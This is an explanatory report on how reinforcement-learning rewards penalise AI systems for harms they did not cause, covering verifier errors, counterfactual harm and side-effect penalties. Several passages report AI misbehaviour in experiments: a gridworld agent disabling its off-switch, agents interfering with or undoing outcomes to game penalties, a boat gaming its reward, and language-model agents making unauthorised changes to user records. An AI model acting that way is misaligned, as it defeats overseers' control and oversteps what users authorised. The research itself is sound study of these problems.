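# Penalising AI systems for harms they did not cause

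## How a training signal can punish a system for something it did not do

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does, then making high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Researchers long used it mostly for game-playing systems and simulated robots. Developers now also use it to train large language models to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write code.

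The score sometimes has nothing to do with what the system did. A checking program may reject a correct answer because it is written as a decimal instead of a fraction, or a server may go down halfway through a task and the attempt counts as a failure. The algorithm then makes some behaviour less likely because of an outcome that the behaviour did not cause. In this report, such an error is called a *misattributed penalty*. The opposite error is a *wrongful excuse*, where the system did cause a harm but is not penalised for it. Most ways of removing misattributed penalties lead to more wrongful excuses.

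### Rewards, policies and updates

A system chooses actions according to its *policy*, which gives every possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A *trajectory* is the full record of the observations and actions in one attempt. *Rewards* are the scores given during the attempt, and their sum is the trajectory's *return*. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

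Policy-gradient methods do this by trial. The algorithm samples trajectories from the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and then shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; w_t\Big],$$

which raises the log-probability of each action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ in proportion to a weight $w_t$. In the simplest version the weight is the return of the whole trajectory, so a single bad event pushes down everything the system did in that attempt. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of a teaching course, points out that this makes little sense for rewards that came before an action, and shows that dropping them leaves the expected gradient unchanged. That removes blame for the past. It does nothing about a bad event that came after the action and had nothing to do with it.

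A more common weight is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an attempt did than some average. Its sign decides between encouragement and discouragement. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the algorithm draws a group of attempts at the same question (64 in the original experiments) and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

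When the reward arrives only at the end, every token of attempt $i$ gets this same number.

Suppose a group has eight attempts, four right and four wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the checker mistakenly rejects one of the right attempts, that attempt's advantage drops to about −0.77, and the update discourages every step of a sound solution. The three right attempts that still pass rise to about +1.29, and the four wrong ones are penalised less, at about −0.77. If all eight score alike, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the group adds almost nothing to the gradient, however many of its attempts were wrong. A fault that fails the whole group therefore wastes computation rather than training the system against correct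 work.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards come from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks each attempt right or wrong. For tasks without a checkable answer, human raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a *reward model* on many such comparisons to predict the raters' picks, then use its scores as rewards. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and adjust the policy on the comparisons themselves. In both cases, a penalty means losing a comparison. A *label flip* occurs when the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one, and it counts against the better response. The simplest model of this error gives every label the same chance of flipping.

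### What it means not to have caused a harm

Under the standard legal test for causation, the "but-for" test, an act did not cause a harm that would have happened without it. By the same test, a training penalty is misattributed if the harm would have occurred even if the system had acted differently or not at all.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on a formula for this test, the probability of necessity. For an act $X$ and a harm $Y$ that both occurred, it is

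$$PN = P(Y_{X=\text{false}} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\, Y = \text{true}),$$

the probability that the harm would have been absent had the act been absent. Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a score that counts deaths cannot tell them apart. The but-for test can. Nobody who dies under treatment 1 would have lived without it, and any penalty for those deaths is misattributed. Under treatment 2, one patient in ten dies who would have lived.

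Outcome data alone are not enough to calculate this probability, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug. The calculation also requires a model of how the causes work and a decision about what "without" means. Richens and colleagues compare against a default action, and the natural default depends on the case. It is a placebo for a drug, for example, and standard clinical practice for a doctor accused of negligence.

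Treatment 2 also shows a more awkward problem with the but-for test. The drug kills one patient in five, but under the test it is responsible for the death of only one in ten. The other patients it kills would have died of the disease anyway, so the test leaves out their deaths even though the drug caused them. The same error occurs whenever two causes are present and either would have been enough on its own.

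Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* takes the usual illustration from the philosophical literature. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, and if Billy had not thrown, Suzy's still would have. So under the test, neither child caused the bottle to break.

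The theory of *actual causation* repairs the test by allowing a contingency. In Halpern and Pearl's definition, on which Chockler and Halpern build, an act is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some suitable change to the other circumstances. If Billy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy, so her throw is a cause. This condition alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, since the outcome depends on him if Suzy does not throw. A further condition rules this out by requiring that the outcome still follow from the act in the changed circumstances when we reset other steps along the causal path to their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so if we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw, the bottle does not break even though Billy throws.

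The verdict on Billy needs a model with a variable for whose rock hit. If the model only represents who threw and whether the bottle broke, the same definition makes both children causes. Training logs presumably have the same limit: if a log shows only that two agents edited a file and that the tests then failed, no definition of causation will extract a finer verdict from it. (Chockler and Halpern go on to grade shares of responsibility, which matters for teams of agents.)

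Three kinds of bad feedback can penalise a system for harm it did not cause. Mislabelled feedback is an honest error, in which a checker or rater marks good work as bad. Scapegoated feedback blames the wrong party for a real harm, for instance an agent whose teammate made the mistake, or a chatbot whose user does not want to admit fault. Falsified feedback is a label that someone enters knowing it is wrong, often to steer what the system learns. The way an error arose does not determine how much it damages the policy.

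### Noise or bias

Say the system is in situation $s$ and picks action $a$, and the score that comes back is $r - c$, where $r$ is the reward it ought to get and $c$ is a misattributed penalty. The expected gradient then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, c].$$

The left part is the training that the developers wanted, and the right part is the error. Suppose first that $c$ is statistically independent of $a$ given $s$, meaning that in this situation the penalty falls just as often and just as hard whatever the system does. Then the average penalty comes out of the expectation as a constant, and what remains is

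$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid s] \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid s] \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid s]\; \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to one, whatever the parameters, so their gradients add up to zero. Course notes from Stanford CS229 use the same identity to justify subtracting from the return a *baseline*, a reference value that depends only on the situation. Engineers subtract baselines to steady the updates. Rosenberg (2021) adds that the estimate stays unbiased even with a random baseline, provided that the baseline depends only on the situation and on earlier data. A penalty that does not depend on the action amounts to an unintended baseline.

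The term has zero mean but nonzero variance, so by OpenAI's account it adds noise, and training needs more sample trajectories to average out that noise. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) gives the general rule that gradient estimates with lower variance usually converge faster.

Now let the penalty depend on the action, and write $\bar c(s,a)$ for the average penalty that accompanies action $a$. Nothing cancels any more. The error term becomes

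$$-\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \bar c(s,a),$$

which is exactly the gradient one would follow in order to attract as few penalties as possible. The policy moves away from whatever actions the penalties accompany, whether or not those actions brought about any harm. More data only makes this term more precise. This is bias, and averaging doesn't touch it.

Independence is a stricter condition than it sounds. A verifier that rejects a random fifth of all correct answers does not meet it, because this error cannot affect wrong answers, so the penalty depends on what the system did. Correct answers now earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones still earn 0. The update points in the right direction but is weaker. Youden's index, the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong ones that pass, measures its remaining strength. A correlated error can therefore weaken the training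 signal without reversing it, and only a larger or more selective error would reverse it.

The claim that an independent penalty only adds variance applies to the expected gradient of a plain update. GRPO changes the update by dividing by the spread of the group's rewards and by *clipping*, which means that once an update has raised a token's probability by more than a set ratio, commonly 20%, raising it further does not improve the objective. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on coin-flip rewards that were unrelated to the answer. The average advantage was zero, yet the policies changed systematically. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (roughly, how widely it spreads its probability over different answers) fell steadily with clipping on and rose with it off. Chen and colleagues derive part of this from effects that grow with the square of the step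 size. In a toy policy with two actions and no clipping, random rewards on average make the policy more one-sided if the likelier action has a probability below 0.824, and less one-sided if it is above that. Random rewards can sharpen or flatten a policy's existing preferences, though they carry no information about which of them are right.

Some models even improve when rewarded at random. In the same experiments, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on the MATH500 mathematics test rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training on coin-flip rewards, before the gradients exploded at around step 150. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues with first showing such gains, in Qwen2.5-Math models, under both incorrect and random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contamination, meaning that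 the model had already seen the test problems in earlier training. Chen and colleagues think contamination cannot fully explain the gains, because they found some outside the Qwen family and none in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They argue that a model improves when most of its answers are already correct, because concentrating its probability on the answers it already favours then helps. On a harder set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted without improving. These gains seem a poor reason to worry less about wrong penalties, because any benefit comes from what the model already knew.

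### An illustration: the alarm sites

The qualification "given the situation" raises a difficulty because systems partly choose their situations. If a penalty applies to every system in a certain place, whatever it does there, the penalty still depends on the system's decision to go there.

In an invented example, a security robot can go to the site of an alarm or stay away. Harm follows 30% of alarms if the robot stays away, and its help lowers that to 10% if it goes. The developers want less harm, so they give the robot a penalty of 1 for any harm at a site where it is present.

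Attending now earns −0.1 on average, and staying away earns 0. If $p$ is the probability of attending, the expected reward is $-0.1p$, which is highest at $p = 0$. The robot learns to stay away, and harm goes from 10% of alarms to 30%. Other scoring rules give other lessons:

| Scoring rule | Attend | Stay away | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 1 for harm where it is present | −0.1 | 0 | to stay away |
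| Charge 1 for harm at any alarm site | −0.1 | −0.3 | to attend |
| Charge 1 only for harm it caused (supposing it never causes any) | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Score it against what would have happened without it | +0.2 | 0 | to attend |

The last rule uses a *counterfactual baseline*, which is the 30% harm expected without the robot. Subtracting the 10% that occurs with the robot present gives +0.2.

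Penalising the robot for harm at any alarm site gives it the right incentive, even though this looks like the least fair rule in the table. The robot is penalised for burglaries at places it never went near, but the 0.3 of harm expected without it counts equally against both choices. That 0.3 therefore cancels, as in the derivation, and the difference between the choices is again 0.2. The counterfactual rule adds the 0.3 back to both choices, which leaves the difference unchanged. The first rule fails because its penalties depend on where the robot goes.

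A larger sample does not help either, because the misleading gap becomes detectable almost as soon as the correct one. By a rough calculation, the correct gap of 0.2 under the any-site rule reaches two standard errors after about 30 alarms of each kind, and the misleading gap of 0.1 under the presence rule does so after about 36.

The rule that penalises the robot only for harm it caused never misattributes a penalty, but it still gives the robot no reason to turn up, because it awards no credit for prevention. The averages also don't show what the robot did. In 100 visits it may have prevented 20 harms and caused none, in which case all ten penalties were misattributed. Or it may have prevented 25 and caused 5, in which case half of the penalties were deserved. The harm rates and the score of +0.2 are the same in both cases. The measure of harm that Richens and colleagues propose would distinguish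 them, at 0 and 0.05 per visit, but it requires a causal model.

In a financial parallel, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment whose return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant could make a trade that adds $10 for certain. If its objective penalises variance, it never makes that trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment. The objective cannot distinguish losses the assistant causes from market swings that would have happened anyway, so getting out of the investment looks safe.

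A counterfactual baseline can also be wrong. Someone has to estimate how often harm would occur without the robot, and the obvious source is the sites it skipped. Suppose the robot goes to the worst alarms, where harm would have followed 50% of the time, and reduces that to 35%. If the quieter sites it skipped have a harm rate of 30%, the robot appears to cause harm, even though it prevented harm in 15 cases out of 100.

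### Corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) defines the general form of this problem. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a true reward for each state. It adds a *corruption function* $C_s$, which in each state turns the true reward $\dot r(s)$ into the reward that the system observes, $\hat r(s) = C_s(\dot r(s))$. The system observes only $\hat r$ but has to achieve a high true reward $\dot r$. This is harder than learning from a noisy reward, which most methods tolerate, because the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one. The paper's list of causes includes bugs and misjudgements in an evaluating program, a deceived supervisor, and a hijacked channel, which resemble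 the mislabelled, scapegoated and falsified feedback described above.

If the corruption function can be anything, no system can learn the true reward. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which good states are bad and the corruption cancels the change in observed reward. Both environments produce the same observations, so a policy acts identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. In the worst case, any policy falls short of the best possible one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Learning the true reward therefore requires some assumption about where the errors are.

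Their examples mostly concern rewards that are too high, as when a boat in a racing game circles a lagoon hitting the same targets and loses every race. The definition also covers rewards that are too low, but I would not treat the two cases as symmetric.

A system keeps returning to a state whose reward is falsely high, where somebody may notice the error, but it avoids a state whose reward is falsely low and so stops gathering the evidence that could show the reward was wrong. Everitt and colleagues mention the case of a single good state whose observed reward is corrupted to 0, mainly to exclude it by assumption when they prove their stronger negative results. One of their remedies, *quantilisation*, has the system pick at random among the states with high observed reward instead of choosing the highest. This reduces the effect of a few inflated states, but the system still never picks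 a good state that a false penalty has pushed out of the top group.

*Decoupled feedback* carries over better. The system can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another, for instance from a person's report about somewhere else. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, a state's true reward can be learned from a single report received in a state that the designers know to be safe, or from a majority vote among reports received in more than $2q$ different states. The security robot would need reports of what happened at the alarms it skipped, and an independent observer's account of those it attended. The guarantee assumes that corruption depends on where the system is when it receives a report, and not on what the report is about. A faulty sensor fits that assumption, but a rater who blames the machine wherever it appears does not, because the same error turns up in every report.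 Everitt and colleagues expect that human misjudgements of this sort need different assumptions.

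## Side-effect penalties that charge an agent for changes made by others

A reward function usually covers only the task. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room loses nothing if it knocks over a vase on the way, and designers cannot list in advance everything it should leave alone. Researchers have tried to address this with a general penalty for changing the world. But the world also changes when the robot does nothing, and a carelessly designed penalty penalises the robot for changes that other people make.

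### The penalty and the deviation measure

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that receive at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline state* it is compared with. "Baseline" here means a possible state of the world, not the reference value that engineers subtract from a return. The function $d$ measures how much the two states differ, and the weight $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. With a suitable weight, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

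One simple choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Its trouble is that any irreversible change takes it to its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead use *relative reachability*. They define the reachability $R(x; y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$ that the agent can achieve, where $N$ is the number of steps it needs and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is just the probability of ever getting there. If $b$ is the baseline state and there are $n$ states in all, the deviation of state $x$ is

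$$d(x;\, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\},$$

the average loss of reachability over all states. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

### Three baselines

In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can take a route that leaves the dish alone or an equally long one that knocks the dish off the belt.

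Suppose the baseline is the starting state, in which the dish is intact. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. If half of all states contain it, and the agent could have reached every one of them at the start, the deviation is 0.5, and the agent receives a penalty of $\beta/2$ at every step until the episode ends. The penalty is misattributed, since the person ate the sushi. The agent can still reduce it by knocking the dish off the belt, which keeps many of those states within reach. So the agent learns to stop the person from eating the sushi, behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

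The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so states with sushi can't be reached from either the baseline or the actual state, and the agent is not penalised for the meal.

A second gridworld shows a problem with this baseline. The belt now carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after the rescue the agent's world differs from the baseline for the rest of the episode, and states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than they would have been. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state that is three steps away for the agent, but that the baseline has already reached, adds about 0.03 to the sum. This penalty is small, but it applies at every step. The agent can stop it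 by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. The attribution is correct here, since the agent did cause the vase to survive, but the agent is penalised for a beneficial effect.

Whether the agent has an incentive to offset the rescue depends on how deviation is measured. If $\gamma_r = 1$ and only losses of reachability count, the rescue incurs no penalty, because the agent could still break the vase later. If gains also count, the rescue always incurs a penalty that the agent can reduce by offsetting.

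The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. In the sushi world, the person eats either way, so the agent is not penalised for it. In the vase world, the agent is penalised once for the rescue, when it earns the reward. From the next step on, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent would be penalised for putting it back but not for leaving it alone.

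Comparing only the two states would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate doing nothing from both states and compare the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalised for putting it on the belt.

The experiments used simple reinforcement learners trained for 10,000 episodes with 20 random seeds. Results were scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, and each penalty's score comes from the best of eight weights from 0.1 to 300. In the sushi world, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, while an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8. The two routes are equally long, so even a small penalty decides between them. Both inaction baselines scored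 close to 1. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, compared with 0.98 for no penalty, and every measure did well with the stepwise inaction baseline.

An agent with a side-effect penalty can thus do worse than one without. The penalty did help in a third gridworld, where the agent has to push a box out of its way and the shortest route jams the box in a corner. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with the relative reachability penalty, whichever baseline was used.

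In the sushi world, the starting-state baseline did not cause interference when used with the simple difficulty-of-return measure. This apparent exception fits the earlier point about penalties that don't depend on the action. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 and did not affect its choice of route.

### Attainable utility preservation

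Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could still get under that reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent receives

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

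The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what the designer wants. The gridworld tests used random rewards, 30 by default, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues introduced the comparison with $\varnothing$ at every step, called stepwise inaction, and Krakovna and colleagues then extended it in a revision of their own paper.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch loses no abilities and gains many, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalise it for doing so. In the tests, an agent with a losses-only penalty did disable the switch.

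Turner and colleagues also changed the baseline but kept the rest of the method the same. In their interference test, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not block it. Their offsetting test reuses the vase on the belt.

| Baseline | Sushi (discounted relative reachability) | Pallet (attainable utility) | Vase (both measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent removes the dish | Agent blocks the pallet | Agent keeps it safe |
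| Inaction | Agent leaves the dish | Agent lets it pass | Agent puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the dish | Agent lets it pass | Agent keeps it safe |

Both deviation measures fail with the same baselines, which is decent evidence that the choice of baseline causes the failures. However, the researchers built all of the test environments to provoke these failures, and the environments are tiny.

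Both penalties require an action that counts as doing nothing and a way of knowing what would happen after it. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator for this. Relative reachability also requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation needs only the $Q_i$, which the agent can learn. A version of it without a simulator passed the pallet and vase tests but failed the off-switch test, where the effect of an action takes longer to show. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents, replacing the $Q_i$ with scores from overseers and using a weight that adjusts to observed failures.

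### Harms that doing nothing would also cause

Krakovna and colleagues raise an objection to the stepwise baseline, which they prefer. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee inside spills, so the agent is not penalised if it spills the coffee while driving safely. The baseline removes a misattributed penalty in the sushi world, but here it wrongly excuses the agent because the spill would have happened anyway. The but-for test excuses both rock-throwers for the same reason.

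They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. I think this weakens the case for the penalty considerably. Its appeal was that nobody had to list what the agent should leave alone in each task, but a designer now has to specify what the agent should do by default.

These penalties can also discourage agents from helping. Any measure that counts rescuing the vase as a change penalises the agent for it, and in the experiments the agent rescued the vase only because the task reward was much larger than the penalty. An agent with a different task that came across a vase about to fall would score higher by letting it fall.

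### Penalising only harm to someone

Richens and colleagues avoid this cost by counting only changes that leave a person worse off. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in context $x$ and the outcome was $y$. With $U$ for the person's utility and $\bar a$ for a default action, the *counterfactual harm* is

$$h(a,x,y) = \int P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}\, dy^*.$$

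The harm $h$ is the average amount by which the person is worse off than the default action would have left them in the same circumstances, which are inferred from what actually happened. Outcomes in which the person is better off count as zero harm, so a rescue is not penalised. The agent maximises utility minus a multiple of $h$.

This fixes the investment example, in which an assistant that disliked variance refused a certain $10 gain and preferred to shrink the investment. If the default is to leave the investment alone, a market fall affects both the actual and the hypothetical portfolio, so it causes no harm by this definition. The harm-averse assistant either makes the $10 trade or enlarges the investment, depending on how heavily it weighs harm, and never lowers the expected return. In a more realistic calculation, Richens and colleagues used a published dose-response model for the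 drug aripiprazole. A dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment effect by only 2%.

They also claim that standard statistical learning cannot reliably avoid harm of this kind. Standard methods maximise what they call a *factual objective*, a score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Their theorem is that for any such objective, some change in how outcomes arise would make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do less harm without reducing utility. Retraining in the changed environment with the same objective does not help. The theorem assumes a mild condition, roughly that the person's preferences among at least three actions depend on how things turn out.

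In the earlier example, treatment 1 sometimes fails to work and treatment 2 sometimes kills, and 80% of patients survive under either. A developer could increase the objective's penalty for deaths after treatment 2, and the system would then choose treatment 1. Now suppose the drugs change so that treatment 1 sometimes kills and treatment 2 sometimes fails to work, while survival stays at 80% for both. The old objective still favours treatment 1, which is now the harmful choice, and no one could tell from the survival figures.

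The theorem shows that a damaging change exists for every fixed objective, but it doesn't show that such a change is likely. A developer who heard about the new drugs could also rewrite the objective, but would be using causal knowledge that the outcomes alone do not supply, which is Richens and colleagues' point.

Their own method needs a lot of that knowledge. It requires the causal model, the default action and the person's utility function. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how much can depend on the causal model. They extend the approach to sequences of decisions by subtracting a multiple of the *harm rate* from each outcome. The harm rate is the share of people in a given state who would have done better under a reference action. In an example with four patients over two visits, operating at both visits gives a total benefit of 30 and a harm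 rate of one half. Switching to medication at the second visit gives a total benefit of 29 and a harm rate of one quarter.

To calculate the harm rate, Li and colleagues need the correlation $\rho$ between a patient's outcomes with and without surgery. No data can reveal $\rho$. Suppose surgery improves outcomes by one point on average, and outcomes under either option have a standard deviation of one point. Under their formula for normally distributed outcomes, surgery harms about 1% of patients if $\rho$ is 0.9, 24% if it is 0, and 30% if it is −0.9. All three values of $\rho$ fit the same trial results, so they recommend trying a range of values. They report that their method reduced harm in simulations while keeping outcomes fairly high, and they also apply it to HIV treatment records. Their harm term covers only the immediate outcome of each decision, so it leaves out harm that appears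 several steps later.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* that rankings by counterfactual harm can run in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. The circle arises because Sawant and Stensrud count harmed patients regardless of how much each one loses, and change the default with every comparison. Richens and colleagues weigh each loss by its size, and if they keep one default, every action gets a single score and no circle can form. The choice of default is still a weakness, because a different default can reorder the treatments.

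Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which ordinary trials can estimate. This avoids relying on the unknowable correlation, but it cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

### Penalising actual causes

The simple form of counterfactual harm also assigns no harm to the driver who spills the coffee if doing nothing is the default. Richens and colleagues offer a path-dependent version for complicated cases. In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau (2022) instead builds the Halpern–Pearl definition into the reward.

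His test case is a camper in a dry forest. A safe campsite is worth 10 and an unsafe one, which is easier to reach, is worth 20, but a campfire at the unsafe site burns the forest down, which subtracts 100. A pyromaniac will burn the forest sooner or later whatever the camper does. The loss of 100 is therefore the same for every choice, so an ordinary learner camps at the unsafe site. The campfire there is not a cause under a but-for test, because the forest was going to burn anyway, but it is a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because the fire depends on it in the contingency where the pyromaniac does nothing.

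The learner should not pay for the pyromaniac's fires, so Herlau adds a condition that it can be to blame only for events it can influence. He could not simply ask whether the learner changes the probability that the pyromaniac strikes. By burning the forest first, the learner ends the episode before the pyromaniac acts, which makes it look as if it had controlled him. Herlau measures time instead:

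$$B = 1 - \frac{T(s_t, a_t)}{T^{+}(s_t)},$$

where $T$ is the expected number of steps until the event after the chosen action, and $T^{+}$ is the longest delay that the learner could have secured. $T^{+}$ carries over from earlier steps, so a reckless act still counts if everything after it was careful. It resets if the learner gets back to safety, so a habitually reckless driver who has an accident while driving carefully is not to blame for it. The learner pays the cost of the outcome multiplied by the highest $B$ among its actual causes.

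In the experiments, $B$ was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac. Unsafe camping was therefore worth about 20 − 99 = −79 and safe camping about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, so the learner camped safely. When the learner's actions did not always take effect, blame for the campfire fell to 0.741 and blame for the pyromaniac rose only to 0.016.

The designer has to supply the causal diagram and the rules that connect it to states of the environment, and the learner works out only which variables it can influence. Herlau tested the method on this one problem, whose diagram has only a few variables. Larger diagrams could require a lot of computation, since deciding actual causation is NP-hard in general (no known method solves every case efficiently). *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing incidents among autonomous agents, limits the computation by first discarding commands whose effects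 never reached the outcome and then searching exhaustively within a small part of the record.

Designers must also choose a definition of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes accounts that require the decision to cause the harm from accounts based on whether the person would have been better off without the decision, and *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) describes considerable disagreement about actual causation. For reinforcement learning with explicit norms, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes a filter similar to Herlau's. It penalises the agent for not complying with an overridden norm only if the agent, and not an outside cause, was responsible for the override.

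### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents that work in email or business software leave a log of their own actions, so evaluators do not need a baseline state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. A program extracts every change the agent made and compares it with a list of changes the user authorised. Edits made by anyone else would not be included in the comparison. The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and many of these runs came from tasks with an ambiguous request, where the agent should have asked first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

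Someone has to list the permitted changes for each task, and a log of actions omits harms that the agent let happen. The benchmark also doesn't test the sushi problem, because nobody else edits the records during a task. That is the only reason its program can reconstruct the final state from the agent's changes alone.

Checks on an application's final state can have the opposite fault and miss side effects that the agent did cause. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs from two benchmarks and added unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. A run that sends one of the requests twice still passes because the tests don't count the requests. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes this one, and all three would give the duplicate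 full reward. In WorkArena, all 36 runs that filled in an extra form field passed when the check ran once after submission. Abrich wrote these edits by hand after reading the checking code, so the figures don't show how often the checks miss agents' side effects in practice. The AppWorld repair added one assertion per task template to count new records, and it rejected all six duplicates and none of the correct runs.

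## Correct answers marked wrong by automatic checkers

A verifier for mathematics usually compares the model's final answer with a stored one, and a verifier for code runs the program against a set of tests. Both sometimes reject correct work. This error is called a *false negative*, and it penalises the model for a mistake it did not make. The opposite error, rewarding a wrong answer, is called a *false positive*.

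### How verifiers reject correct work

The crudest mathematics verifiers accept an answer only if it exactly matches the stored one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 12/36, which such a verifier rejects if the stored answer is 1/3. The paper also cites an analysis of a mathematics training set in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected were correct.

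That 38% is a share of rejected answers. The *false negative rate* is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and it can be much lower or higher than 38%. Suppose the verifier accepts 50 answers out of 100, all of them correct. If 38% of the 50 rejected answers are also correct, the verifier has rejected 19 of the 69 correct answers, a false negative rate of 28%. If it accepts only 10 out of 100, again all correct, the same 38% gives a false negative rate of 77%.

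A checker can also reject a correct answer because the problem has several valid answers and the key lists only one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, randomly sampled 20 answers from a set that earlier researchers had labelled incorrect and found that 8 were correct. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the set, partly because some keys were incomplete and partly because the original comparison had missed equivalent answers.

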